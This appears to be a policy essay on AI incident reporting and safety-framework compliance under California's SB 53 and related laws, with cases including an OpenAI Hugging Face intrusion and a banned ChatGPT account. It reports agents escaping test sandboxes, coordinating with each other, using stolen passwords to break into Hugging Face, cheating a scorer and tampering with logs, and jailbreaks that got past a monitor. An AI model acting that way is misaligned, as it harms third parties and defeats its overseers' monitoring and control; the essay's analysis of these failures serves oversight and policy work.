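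Suppose, using invented numbers, that there was a 1 in 1,000 chance the model would attempt something serious, a 1 in 20 chance the attempt would succeed, and an 80% chance the missing safeguards would have prevented that success. The added risk would be 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.8, or 1 in 25,000. If the model were much better at acting autonomously and would succeed half the time, the added risk would be 1 in 2,500. The tests from February don't show which figure is closer to the truth.

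GPT-5.3-Codex probably added little risk, mainly because there was little sign that it would attempt serious harm. The bigger concern was that OpenAI didn't have adequate safeguards ready for the model's successors. In July, later OpenAI models reportedly operated on their own for days while breaking into Hugging Face's systems. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, reports that Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said the model responsible clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now.

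The alleged breach was a useful warning, much like the White findings at the Pilgrim nuclear plant, though the July intrusion doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous in February.

The system card also describes a danger that the complaint didn't cover. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute took about ten hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single trick that works on many forbidden requests. With up to 200 tries per request, it succeeded on about 78% of a set of forbidden cyber requests. Other testers found six universal jailbreaks that got past OpenAI's monitor. OpenAI decided the jailbreaks didn't need to delay the launch, partly because it had other protections, such as investigating and banning suspicious accounts.

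This weakness could easily have mattered more than the missing misalignment safeguards, since many people want to carry out cyberattacks. But it is hard to call a breach, because OpenAI decides whether its safeguards against misuse are sufficient.

### The case for compliance triggers

The dispute shows why compliance triggers are useful. Within five days of the release, a group with no access to OpenAI's internal records made a specific allegation, mostly by comparing two public documents. OpenAI had to respond. To estimate the added risk, the group would have needed the company's monitoring records and a good test of autonomy, which even OpenAI didn't have.

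A compliance trigger also doesn't require anyone to estimate a probability. This matters most for new dangers, where there is little evidence. If the Attorney General had to prove that missing safeguards added appreciable risk, a company could avoid penalties by skipping the tests that would reveal the risk.

A promise made in advance can also restrain a company under pressure to release a model, because a binding rule makes it harder to weaken commitments quietly. Gallagher argues that companies will be tempted to weaken their commitments as the commercial stakes rise, since any company that slows down loses ground to competitors.

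But a binding rule also puts pressure on a company to judge that the rule hasn't been triggered. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original framework, said it had created enormous pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions. OpenAI faced a similar incentive with GPT-5.3-Codex, because finding that the model had long-range autonomy would have required safeguards that OpenAI didn't have. A rule works better if it depends on a fact that is harder to dispute, such as whether the company finished a safeguards report before employees began using the model widely.

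### The incentive to write vaguely

The main objection to penalties for breach is that they discourage companies from making clear promises. A company can be shown to have broken a promise to use a particular safeguard, but usually not a promise to use "appropriate" safeguards.

Gallagher gives an example from xAI. In August 2025 the company published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later it released a model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the rule didn't apply because the model was for coding. The conflict was easy to see because xAI had published a number. If it had promised only a suitable level of honesty, critics would have had a much weaker case, even though the model would have lied just as often.

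SB 53 does little to counter this incentive. Johnston told Nolan that the law sets a very low floor, because a company can choose its own safety plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

The fines alone are probably too small to explain why a company would make vague promises. A $1 million penalty means little to OpenAI, which was valued at $730 billion when Gallagher was writing. But a company might choose vague wording to avoid a lawsuit, bad publicity or a long argument about one row of a table.

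### OpenAI's separate framework for the law

On May 28, 2026, less than four months after the complaint, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI names it as its framework under SB 53 and also uses it to meet the EU's code of practice. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. According to Gallagher, Anthropic had similarly published a thinner document for legal compliance just before SB 53 took effect.

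The new framework has three tiers for cyber capability. Tiers 2 and 3 closely match High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI removed the fixed responses.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| **High, or Tier 2, cyber capability** | Requires security controls and safeguards against misuse and misalignment | Measures suited to the model and its deployment, "as appropriate" |
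| **Critical, or Tier 3, cyber capability** | Halt development until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards | No fixed response |
| **Condition for release** | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Residual risk is within "acceptable levels" |

The new framework doesn't require misalignment safeguards. If OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex under it, the Midas Project would have had to argue that the residual risk was above an acceptable level, which OpenAI hasn't published. The new framework also lacks the clause about halting development, so when Astra appeared to reach the Critical level in August, that clause was only in the framework that OpenAI describes as going beyond the law.

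The promises that outsiders could still check are mostly procedural. OpenAI must assess the new framework at least once every 12 months, publish material changes within 30 days, and decide every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. Missing a yearly assessment would be an obvious breach but might add no risk, while releasing a dangerous model with weak safeguards could add a lot of risk without outsiders being able to show a breach easily. Compliance triggers attached to this document would therefore tend to catch harmless breaches and miss serious dangers.

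The new framework has some advantages. It covers harmful manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework leaves out, and has separate tiers for loss of control, although OpenAI calls most of its work in both areas exploratory. It also focuses on residual risk, including the probability and scale of harm, which is closer to what matters than a capability level. If OpenAI published its estimates of that risk and the most it would accept, outsiders could check whether it kept a promise tied to risk.

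It isn't clear that the threat of penalties caused the vague wording. The timing is consistent with that, but OpenAI also needed one document that would satisfy several laws with different definitions, and general language makes that easier. The Preparedness Framework may also keep some legal force, because SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers what a developer says about managing catastrophic risk, whichever document it appears in. If OpenAI claimed to follow the Preparedness Framework and didn't, the Attorney General might still have a case, though the good-faith exemption would make it harder to win.

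Independent audits, which Illinois has adopted, would help establish whether a company kept its promises. But Gallagher points out that an auditor can't do much with a document designed to be easy to comply with, and suggests an independent body should write the standards, as in accounting. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that SB 53 is right not to prescribe standards, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to know which are best.

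As a less ambitious step, California law could require each developer to name specific safeguards for every capability level in its framework, while letting the developer choose them. A developer could still choose weak safeguards, but outsiders could see which ones it had chosen and check whether they were in place.

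## The Hugging Face intrusion and the reporting laws

SB 53 also has a trigger based on outcomes, which requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. A state official said SB 53 didn't require a report.

### How the intrusion came to light

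OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks. To measure the most the models could do, it switched off the safeguards that stop its public models from carrying out cyberattacks. Many copies of the models worked as agents on separate tasks, in sandboxes without direct internet access. The agents used software flaws and other people's exposed passwords to get out of the sandboxes and into Hugging Face's systems.

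Neither model was publicly deployed in the form tested. OpenAI (2026) said in an update to its first public statement that the main one was an internal prototype it never intended to release. Customers could already use the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026), but with safeguards that the test copies lacked. Redwood Research and METR later investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) put Sol's share of the activity at roughly 5%.

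OpenAI set out the sequence of events in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report:

- **Late May:** An OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and noticed that agents were reaching the internet without permission.
- **June 27:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and advised that the test didn't need to stop.
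- **July 5:** After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They blocked the routes they knew about, and cyber tests resumed on July 7.
- **July 11 to 13:** Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face, which had detected and stopped the intrusion, announced it without knowing whose models were responsible.
- **July 17:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.
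- **July 19:** An alert led OpenAI to unusual activity in its own network.
- **July 20:** OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the intrusion, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same event.
- **July 21:** OpenAI told the public.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first, and OpenAI made the connection nine days after it began. OpenAI has monitors that read its models' reasoning, but they weren't running on these tests. The company later found that the current version of the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

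The harm was limited, and nobody was hurt. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) includes Hugging Face's later finding that the agents had accessed the content of only five customer datasets, all apparently related to ExploitGym or a similar test. They had also read some records of search queries. The agents also used four accounts on four other online services.

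About 1,200 agents exchanged messages and 700 of them joined the attack, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. They had already found a way to produce the test's answers without solving the problems. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, since it might reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for cheating, so the break-in didn't raise their scores.

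### The event under SB 53

SB 53 lists four categories of critical safety incident. The first three require harm.

| Category | The July event |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changing or stealing them, that results in death or bodily injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | No. It was a kind of event the law lists, but far below fifty casualties or a billion dollars of damage |
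| Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury | No. OpenAI arguably lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

An event falls under the fourth category only if it meets all of that category's conditions. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis for the Institute for Law and AI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) thought it unclear whether the Hugging Face intrusion met them all.

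One difficulty is whether the agents deceived OpenAI. When Arnold and Llerena were writing in July, the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The investigation published in late August found that the agents had tried to disguise their cheating from the scorer, including by tampering with logs, but had rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. This probably still counts as deceiving OpenAI, because the scorer and the logs belonged to the company and false entries would have misled its staff whatever the agents were trying to do. A lawyer for OpenAI could argue, however, that fooling a scoring program isn't deceiving a company.

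Commentators also disagree about whether SB 53's exception for tests applies. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, while Arnold and Llerena say the exception arguably doesn't apply. Their view fits the text better, because the law excludes only a test designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking inside a sandbox.

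The hardest condition to meet is "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena point out that the event cost little money and was far from causing mass casualties. They add that most improvements in AI abilities increase the possible consequences of what a model does. But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions models that carry out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight or evade their developer's control, and the agents did both. A reasonable official could decide either way, since the law doesn't specify how large an increase is material.

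Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the event "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Snow was clearly right about the first three categories. His conclusion about the fourth is worth reexamining because he spoke more than two weeks before the investigators published their evidence about the logs.

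Legislators had deliberately narrowed the law to address opponents' concerns. According to the Assembly committee's September 2025 analysis, one change limited certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". If the third category had covered any loss of control, OpenAI would have struggled to argue that July's events fell outside it. The same analysis says the reporting system aims to identify potential harms before they become catastrophes, but a developer that has to report only after somebody is hurt can give little warning.

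The lack of a duty to report probably made little difference to what the state knew. A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it, so OpenAI's deadline would have been August 4, two weeks after it told the public. A report has to include only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. OpenAI had published more than that by July 21, and a spokesperson said the company had also been in contact with law enforcement.

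The gap matters more when a company doesn't disclose an incident. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to another incident, in which agents had hijacked a German website in May. OpenAI hadn't disclosed it, and Mission Local reported that SB 53 didn't cover it either.

The state could also learn about such dangers from developers' own risk assessments. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a separate duty for large developers to send the emergency office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But Arnold and Llerena warn that a law that requires companies to report their risk assessments, but sets no minimum standard for them, gives companies a reason to do fewer or weaker ones.

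### The same event in New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, according to Arnold and Llerena. Whether the intrusion counts as one in either state would therefore depend on the same argument about deception and catastrophic risk. New York's reporting rules weren't in force in July 2026, and Illinois enacted its law only that month.

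The EU's rules on "serious incidents" are broader, and its code of practice sets reporting deadlines for developers that sign it.

| | What counts | Deadline for the first report | Start of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | The four categories above | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| **New York, RAISE Act** | The same four categories | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | January 2027 |
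| **EU, AI Act and code of practice** | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights. The code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and 5 days for a cybersecurity breach | August 2025, with EU enforcement from August 2026 |

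The intrusion looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. If the five days started on July 20, when OpenAI linked its models to the attack, the first report would have been due on July 25.

However, the AI Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and OpenAI never planned to sell the main model. Sol was on the market, and Sol agents had copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. The case for a duty to report might therefore rest on Sol, which was responsible for about a twentieth of the activity. It would be strange if the more dangerous model were exempt because its developer considered it unfit for release or never meant to release it.

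### Why a small harm can be highly significant

The harm depended on where the agents went after they escaped. The escape itself was evidence that the sandbox was weaker than OpenAI had thought, and would have been even if the agents had done no damage.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company expects its sandbox to fail in one test out of 1,000. It runs 50 tests and sees a failure. The chance of seeing any failures in 50 tests is about 5% if the company is right, and about 92% if the true rate is one in 20. A failure is therefore about 19 times as likely under the worse rate, so the company should become much less confident in its sandbox.

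Hugging Face's own security team stopped the intrusion. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards, its best monitors weren't running, and staff had let the test continue after the June alert. A hospital or a small business might not have noticed the intrusion in time. The NRC analyses accident precursors for the same reason, that a similar event could end worse in other circumstances.

The intrusion does not show that a catastrophe was close. The agents were trying to pass a test, and some declined to take part in the attack because they judged it unethical. OpenAI also described an unusual combination of circumstances, in which the agents had very large amounts of computing power and none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed in their messages. But Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents in which models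 had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, so the circumstances can't be very unusual.

### Whether developers should have to report near misses

A law could require developers to report near misses, in which a safeguard fails but nobody suffers serious harm. However, there could be a great many of them. Models often cheat on tests, and OpenAI says most cases are simple shortcuts, such as finding the answer on a public website. If a developer ran a million tasks a month, an agent tried to get around a restriction in one of every 1,000, and each attempt counted, the company would file 1,000 reports a month. Reading each report for an hour would take about six full-time staff, and they could easily miss an important one.

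A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The June 27 alert shows that information alone isn't enough. OpenAI's staff knew the system, looked into the alert and still let the test continue, and a state official reading a short report might have done no better.

To keep the volume manageable, Arnold and Llerena would have developers send brief, periodic reports about a wide range of events, perhaps combined and anonymised, and would require a rapid response only for the most severe. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a similar proposal from METR, under which companies would track incidents systematically but investigate only the worst in depth. METR had documented 44 cases of agents acting against users'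 intentions, escaping test environments or faking results. An authority could handle 44 reports, but companies' internal records probably contain many more cases.

Arnold and Llerena also think the current definition puts the steps in the wrong order. A developer has to decide whether an event involved deception and increased catastrophic risk before it knows whether to report, but often nobody can answer those questions without an investigation.

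A simpler trigger would be a model gaining any unauthorised access to a system outside its test environment. This would exclude ordinary cheating, and a developer could usually check its logs to see whether such access had happened. Under a 15-day deadline, what OpenAI's team saw in late May would have led to a report by mid-June, about four weeks before the break-in.

The report might not have prevented anything, but someone at OpenAI would have had to write down what the agents had done and probably show it to a manager. The leaders who handled the July 5 outage hadn't understood the significance of the agents' messages to each other, even though another team had seen some of that activity weeks earlier.

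Mandatory reports would also make the public less dependent on what a company agrees to share. METR and Redwood had unusually generous access, to about 1,300 agent transcripts. But their agreement with OpenAI didn't cover how well its safeguards and response worked, so they didn't examine why the company had missed the early signs.

### OpenAI's request to extend SB 53

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. Its proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development. On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of hacks by agents,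 according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

OpenAI's definition would fit the Hugging Face intrusion well, but it might not cover the earlier takeover of OpenAI's own internal service, because no third party's secrets were at stake. If California used the same definition for reporting, the state could still miss first warning signs like that takeover.

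Critics noted that OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, said the new requirements could protect OpenAI from competition by raising costs for smaller developers, though he accepted that the protections might be necessary. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, points out that OpenAI itself had warned that small companies often couldn't absorb such costs when it wanted fewer rules.

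OpenAI probably does stand to gain. By August 26 it required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol used tools in training or tests, so a law requiring something similar would add little to what it already does. That isn't a good reason to reject the idea, because legislators could limit the duty to developers above SB 53's existing revenue threshold. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had criticised OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, mocked OpenAI's account of its past support for the law but welcomed the specific request. He wrote that many policymakers still hadn't grasped that a model could be dangerous before its release.

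California's legislative session was almost over when OpenAI made the request. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the state had amended SB 53's incident rules. Legislators had held the August hearing, and Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced an investigation into the hack, but no results were public.

Governor Newsom's office responded to criticism by saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". The law provides for yearly recommendations from the state's technology department, starting by January 2027. But according to the committee analysis, these concern the definitions of a frontier model and its developer, so they needn't address what counts as a critical safety incident.

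### What the case implies for deployed models

The intrusion is weak evidence about how often a deployed model would do the same thing. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model breaks into computer infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. Customers also rarely give a model vast computing power to attempt a hacking task that may be impossible.

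But deployed models do far more tasks than models in testing. If the risk per task were 100 times lower and customers ran 10,000 times as many tasks (an invented figure), there would be 100 times as many break-ins. A developer also may not know what an agent is doing on a customer's machine, whereas OpenAI could have stopped its own tests at any point.

The reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois would be even less likely to cover such an event. Suppose the imaginary company's coding agent used a stolen password to break into a supplier's network and finish a customer's task. If nobody was hurt and the damage was below a billion dollars, the first three categories wouldn't apply. The fourth requires deceiving the developer, so deceiving the customer or the supplier wouldn't count. OpenAI's proposed amendment wouldn't cover it either, because it concerns models in training or evaluation.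 The EU's rules would probably fit better, since the model would already be on the market.

A duty to report unauthorised access should therefore apply before and after release. Victims should also have a way to report it, since they may notice it first, as Hugging Face did. SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but the emergency office doesn't have to review their reports.

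## A banned ChatGPT account and the decision not to call the police

On February 10, 2026, a shooter in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed eight people and then herself. The victims were her mother and half-brother, five students at the local secondary school, and a member of its staff, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026). In June 2025 OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account for violating its usage policy. The company considered telling the police but decided not to.

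The danger here came from a customer rather than from OpenAI's own models, as it had in the Hugging Face intrusion. Eight deaths are also far fewer than the thousands that count as severe harm under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The company instead relied on its usage policy and a separate test for contacting the police.

### The decision to ban the account

Two weeks after the attack, OpenAI's vice president of global policy described both decisions in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system had detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had violated the usage policy and whether to refer the account to the police.

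The first question is a compliance trigger, applied to a customer instead of the company. The policy prohibits using ChatGPT for threats, violence or weapons development, and reviewers can check the conversation against it. They still need some judgement, because people also discuss violence in fiction, history and the news. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that reviewers consider the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, and that users can appeal. But reviewers don't have to predict what the user will do, because asking for help with an attack breaks the policy even if the user would never carry it out.

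The ban didn't keep the shooter off ChatGPT, because OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return missed her second account. The company found the account only after her name became public, and then shared it with the police.

Even a fully effective ban would have had a drawback, because once OpenAI shuts somebody out, it can no longer see whether that person is becoming more dangerous. It therefore has to decide whether to call the police using what may be the last evidence it gets.

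### The decision not to call the police

OpenAI said that a referral required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). O’Leary's letter instead said that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning". The difference could matter because a person can be dangerous without having planned anything.

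About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to call the police, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarised in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. The people suing OpenAI say that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). British Columbia is also suing and alleges that OpenAI's leadership overruled its reviewers, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. No court has ruled on these allegations.

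The test required a threat to be imminent as well as credible, so the reviewers could have been right that this threat was credible even if the leadership applied the test correctly. The attack was more than seven months away. Risk in the sense of probability times severity doesn't depend on when the harm would occur, so a test for imminence can exclude a very serious risk.

Timing is worth considering because a distant plan is more likely to come to nothing and leaves more time for somebody else to step in. This reasoning suits a teacher or a doctor, who will probably see the person again and can call the police later if things get worse. It is much weaker for a company that has just closed the person's account and may not see any later warning signs.

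### Whether a referral would have prevented the attack

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in April 2026 for not alerting the police, DW reported. Police said they had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns, according to Castanet, so a call from OpenAI might not have saved anyone.

Calling the police might also have changed a lot. Officers who already knew the household could have taken a report about violence more seriously than one about a stranger, and combined it with information that OpenAI didn't have. CityNews reports that the shooter had written elsewhere online about psychotic breaks and an interest in mass shooters, and that the gaming platform Roblox had banned her account too. The warning signs were spread across several organisations, and it isn't clear that anyone had seen all of them.

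Settling the question would require knowing what the police would have done in June 2025 and whether the effect would have lasted until February. The full conversations might help show how dangerous she appeared, but OpenAI has asked the court to keep them sealed. Its lawyers say that none of the more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. This is relevant to whether OpenAI could have foreseen that particular attack, but is weaker evidence about whether she was dangerous. A judge is due to hear a request to open the records on December 17, according to Infobae.

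### How the test has changed

OpenAI has kept most of the test's wording but now accepts less explicit evidence.

| | Test described for June 2025 | Test published in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk required** | "Imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" | "Imminent and credible risk of harm to others" |
| **Evidence of a plan** | OpenAI found no "credible and imminent planning" | The user need not mention a target, means or timing |
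| **Result for this account** | No referral | OpenAI says it would refer the account |

The omission of "serious physical" may only be shorthand. The change to the evidence required matters more, because OpenAI says it would now report the same account to the police. Mental health and behavioural experts now also help with difficult cases.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with experts "several months ago", before the attack. The letter says the company would refer the account "if it were discovered today", but OpenAI had already discovered it and had a record of the ban. The letter doesn't say whether staff rechecked old bans under the new criteria. When a company loosens a test like this, it would be sensible to recheck the most worrying bans, since the people it banned may still be dangerous.

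OpenAI also promised Canada direct contacts for the police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. It later agreed to include Canadian mental health and legal experts in the office that assesses threats, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say*.

The company has added some responses short of calling the police. Since July 2026 it has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. These measures are easier to justify on weak evidence than a police visit, because a mistake does less damage.

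### What counts of bans and referrals measure

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports of child exploitation to a US clearinghouse in the first half of 2026, and 28 emergency requests from governments for user data. It gives no count of bans for violence or of OpenAI's own referrals to the police.

On October 30, OpenAI said separately that it had made more than 200 police referrals between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that OpenAI gave no figure for any earlier quarter and didn't say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. It also didn't say how many users or conversations the referrals came from. Without those numbers, readers can't tell whether OpenAI is very selective or refers nearly everyone it investigates closely.

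A count of bans would be even harder to interpret. It could rise because ChatGPT gained users, engineers made the detector more sensitive, or a shooting in the news led more people to talk about shootings. None of these would mean more people were planning attacks. The count could also fall while the danger grew, if people planning violence learned to present their questions as fiction.

The main difficulty is that very few people who talk about violence go on to kill anyone. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose OpenAI flags 1 million accounts, 10 of which belong to people who will carry out a serious attack. A test for police referral selects 90% of those 10 accounts and 1% of the others.

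| | Accounts flagged | Share selected | Accounts selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous** | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| **Not dangerous** | 999,990 | 1% | About 10,000 |

The test selects about 10,000 accounts, including 9 of the 10 dangerous ones. A selected account is about 90 times as likely to be dangerous as an average flagged account, so the test is quite informative. But each selected user still has only about a 1 in 1,100 chance of being dangerous.

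Now suppose the number of dangerous users doubles to 20 while the total number of flagged accounts stays the same. The test selects 18 dangerous users instead of 9, so the number of referrals rises from about 10,009 to 10,018. Nobody would notice this increase of less than 0.1% among the usual ups and downs.

### Whether OpenAI should refer more people

If a second, more careful review also kept 90% of the dangerous accounts and 1% of the others, it would reduce the 10,009 accounts to about 108. About 8 of those, or 1 in 13, would be dangerous. OpenAI uses a similar sequence, in which reviewers send a limited number of cases for deeper investigation before anyone contacts the police.

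Suppose police visit everyone OpenAI refers and stop a third of the attackers. They would make about 3,300 visits for each attack they prevented if OpenAI referred people after the first test alone, and about 40 if it waited for the second review. Many people would accept 40 needless visits to prevent a school shooting, but 3,300 would be much harder to defend.

The second review probably wouldn't perform this well in practice. The calculation assumes that its mistakes are independent of the first test's, but both rely on the same conversation. Dark fiction that the first reviewer mistakes for a real threat may mislead the second as well. Police have different information, such as earlier calls to the same address, so a second check by them could be more useful. This supports letting OpenAI pass some doubtful cases to a specialist police team that checks its records before deciding whether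 to visit, but more people's private conversations would then end up with the police.

Mistaken referrals can do serious harm. OpenAI has said that an unannounced police visit can distress a young person and their family. One case it cited as evidence that referrals help was the arrest of a man in Brazil whom investigators accused of discussing plans to kill his son. According to Rijo, the man spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic bracelet, and his lawyer denies that he is guilty. The lawyer also says that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Whether the referral saved a child's life or put an innocent man in jail, investigators should see the replies too, because they can change what a message seems to mean.

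Referring more users to the police could also stop people from asking for help. ChatGPT directs users in distress to helplines and encourages them to talk to someone they trust. A person frightened by their own violent thoughts might never see that advice if they expect to be reported for sharing them. Others might switch to a model that runs on their own computer, where no company can see warning signs. The size of these effects is unknown, but even small ones could matter because many more people have violent thoughts than act on them.

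The June 2025 test still looks too narrow. A user's failure to name a place or a date is weak evidence of safety, and OpenAI was right to stop relying on it. The company should also give less weight to imminence when it is about to ban someone and will no longer be able to see their activity. It can do this and still set a high standard for credibility, which keeps the number of mistaken referrals down.

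### Who should set the threshold

OpenAI still sets its own threshold for reporting users to the police. According to Tom's Hardware, its privacy policy outside the US and EU already allowed it to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public, but left the decision to the company. In November 2026 OpenAI asked a US federal court to dismiss 41 lawsuits over the shooting, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police. The company said it shouldn't be held to the standard for psychotherapists, who have to warn the authorities about a patient's credible threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

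Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, thinks the case shows the risk of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). The Government of British Columbia (2026) has asked for national standards with "clear reporting thresholds" for AI companies.

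Canada's government has proposed a digital safety law, Bill C-34, which had not passed by late September. The bill would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful content and to have protocols for crises involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to the Winnipeg Free Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

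A clear threshold would be difficult to write. If the law required a report for every ban over violence, regulators could easily check compliance, but the police would receive many reports about harmless people. If it required a report for every credible risk, companies would still have to make the same difficult judgement. A penalty for missed reports, with none for needless ones, would push them to report anyone they had doubts about.

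The cybersecurity expert David Bruno made a similar point in the opinion article *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* (2026). He argued that reporting every disturbing conversation would threaten privacy and overwhelm the police, but that the public can't judge a threshold that is kept private.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. To help readers judge the threshold, the report would need to show how many accounts OpenAI flagged, investigated and referred, and how many referrals the police found credible. Those figures would still leave out the dangerous people OpenAI decided not to refer. Outside experts could look for them by reviewing accounts that OpenAI had banned for violence, with the names removed. They should review the cases that came closest to a referral as well as a random sample, because future attackers are so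 rare that a random sample would probably contain none.

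## Anthropic's move from capability levels to risk reports

The imaginary company's late test has a real counterpart at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In October 2024, after a year under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company disclosed four ways in which it had fallen short of its own rules. Anthropic (2026) keeps the list on its page of policy updates:

- It finished its latest evaluations three days after the end of the required three-month interval.
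- It changed the tasks in its test of how well models work by themselves without updating the policy, which on one reading the policy required.
- It left basic elicitation methods, which help testers draw out a model's full ability, out of some evaluations.
- In one area, it hadn't designed its evaluations to establish a required safety margin, which allowed for a sixfold increase in scale.

Anthropic judged that all four breaches posed minimal risk. This is easy to believe of the three-day delay, which the company said gave staff time to improve the tests. It then extended the interval between tests to six months, partly to avoid rushed work. The change allowed about thirty times as much extra delay as the breach had involved, although a fourfold increase in effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) would also require new tests.

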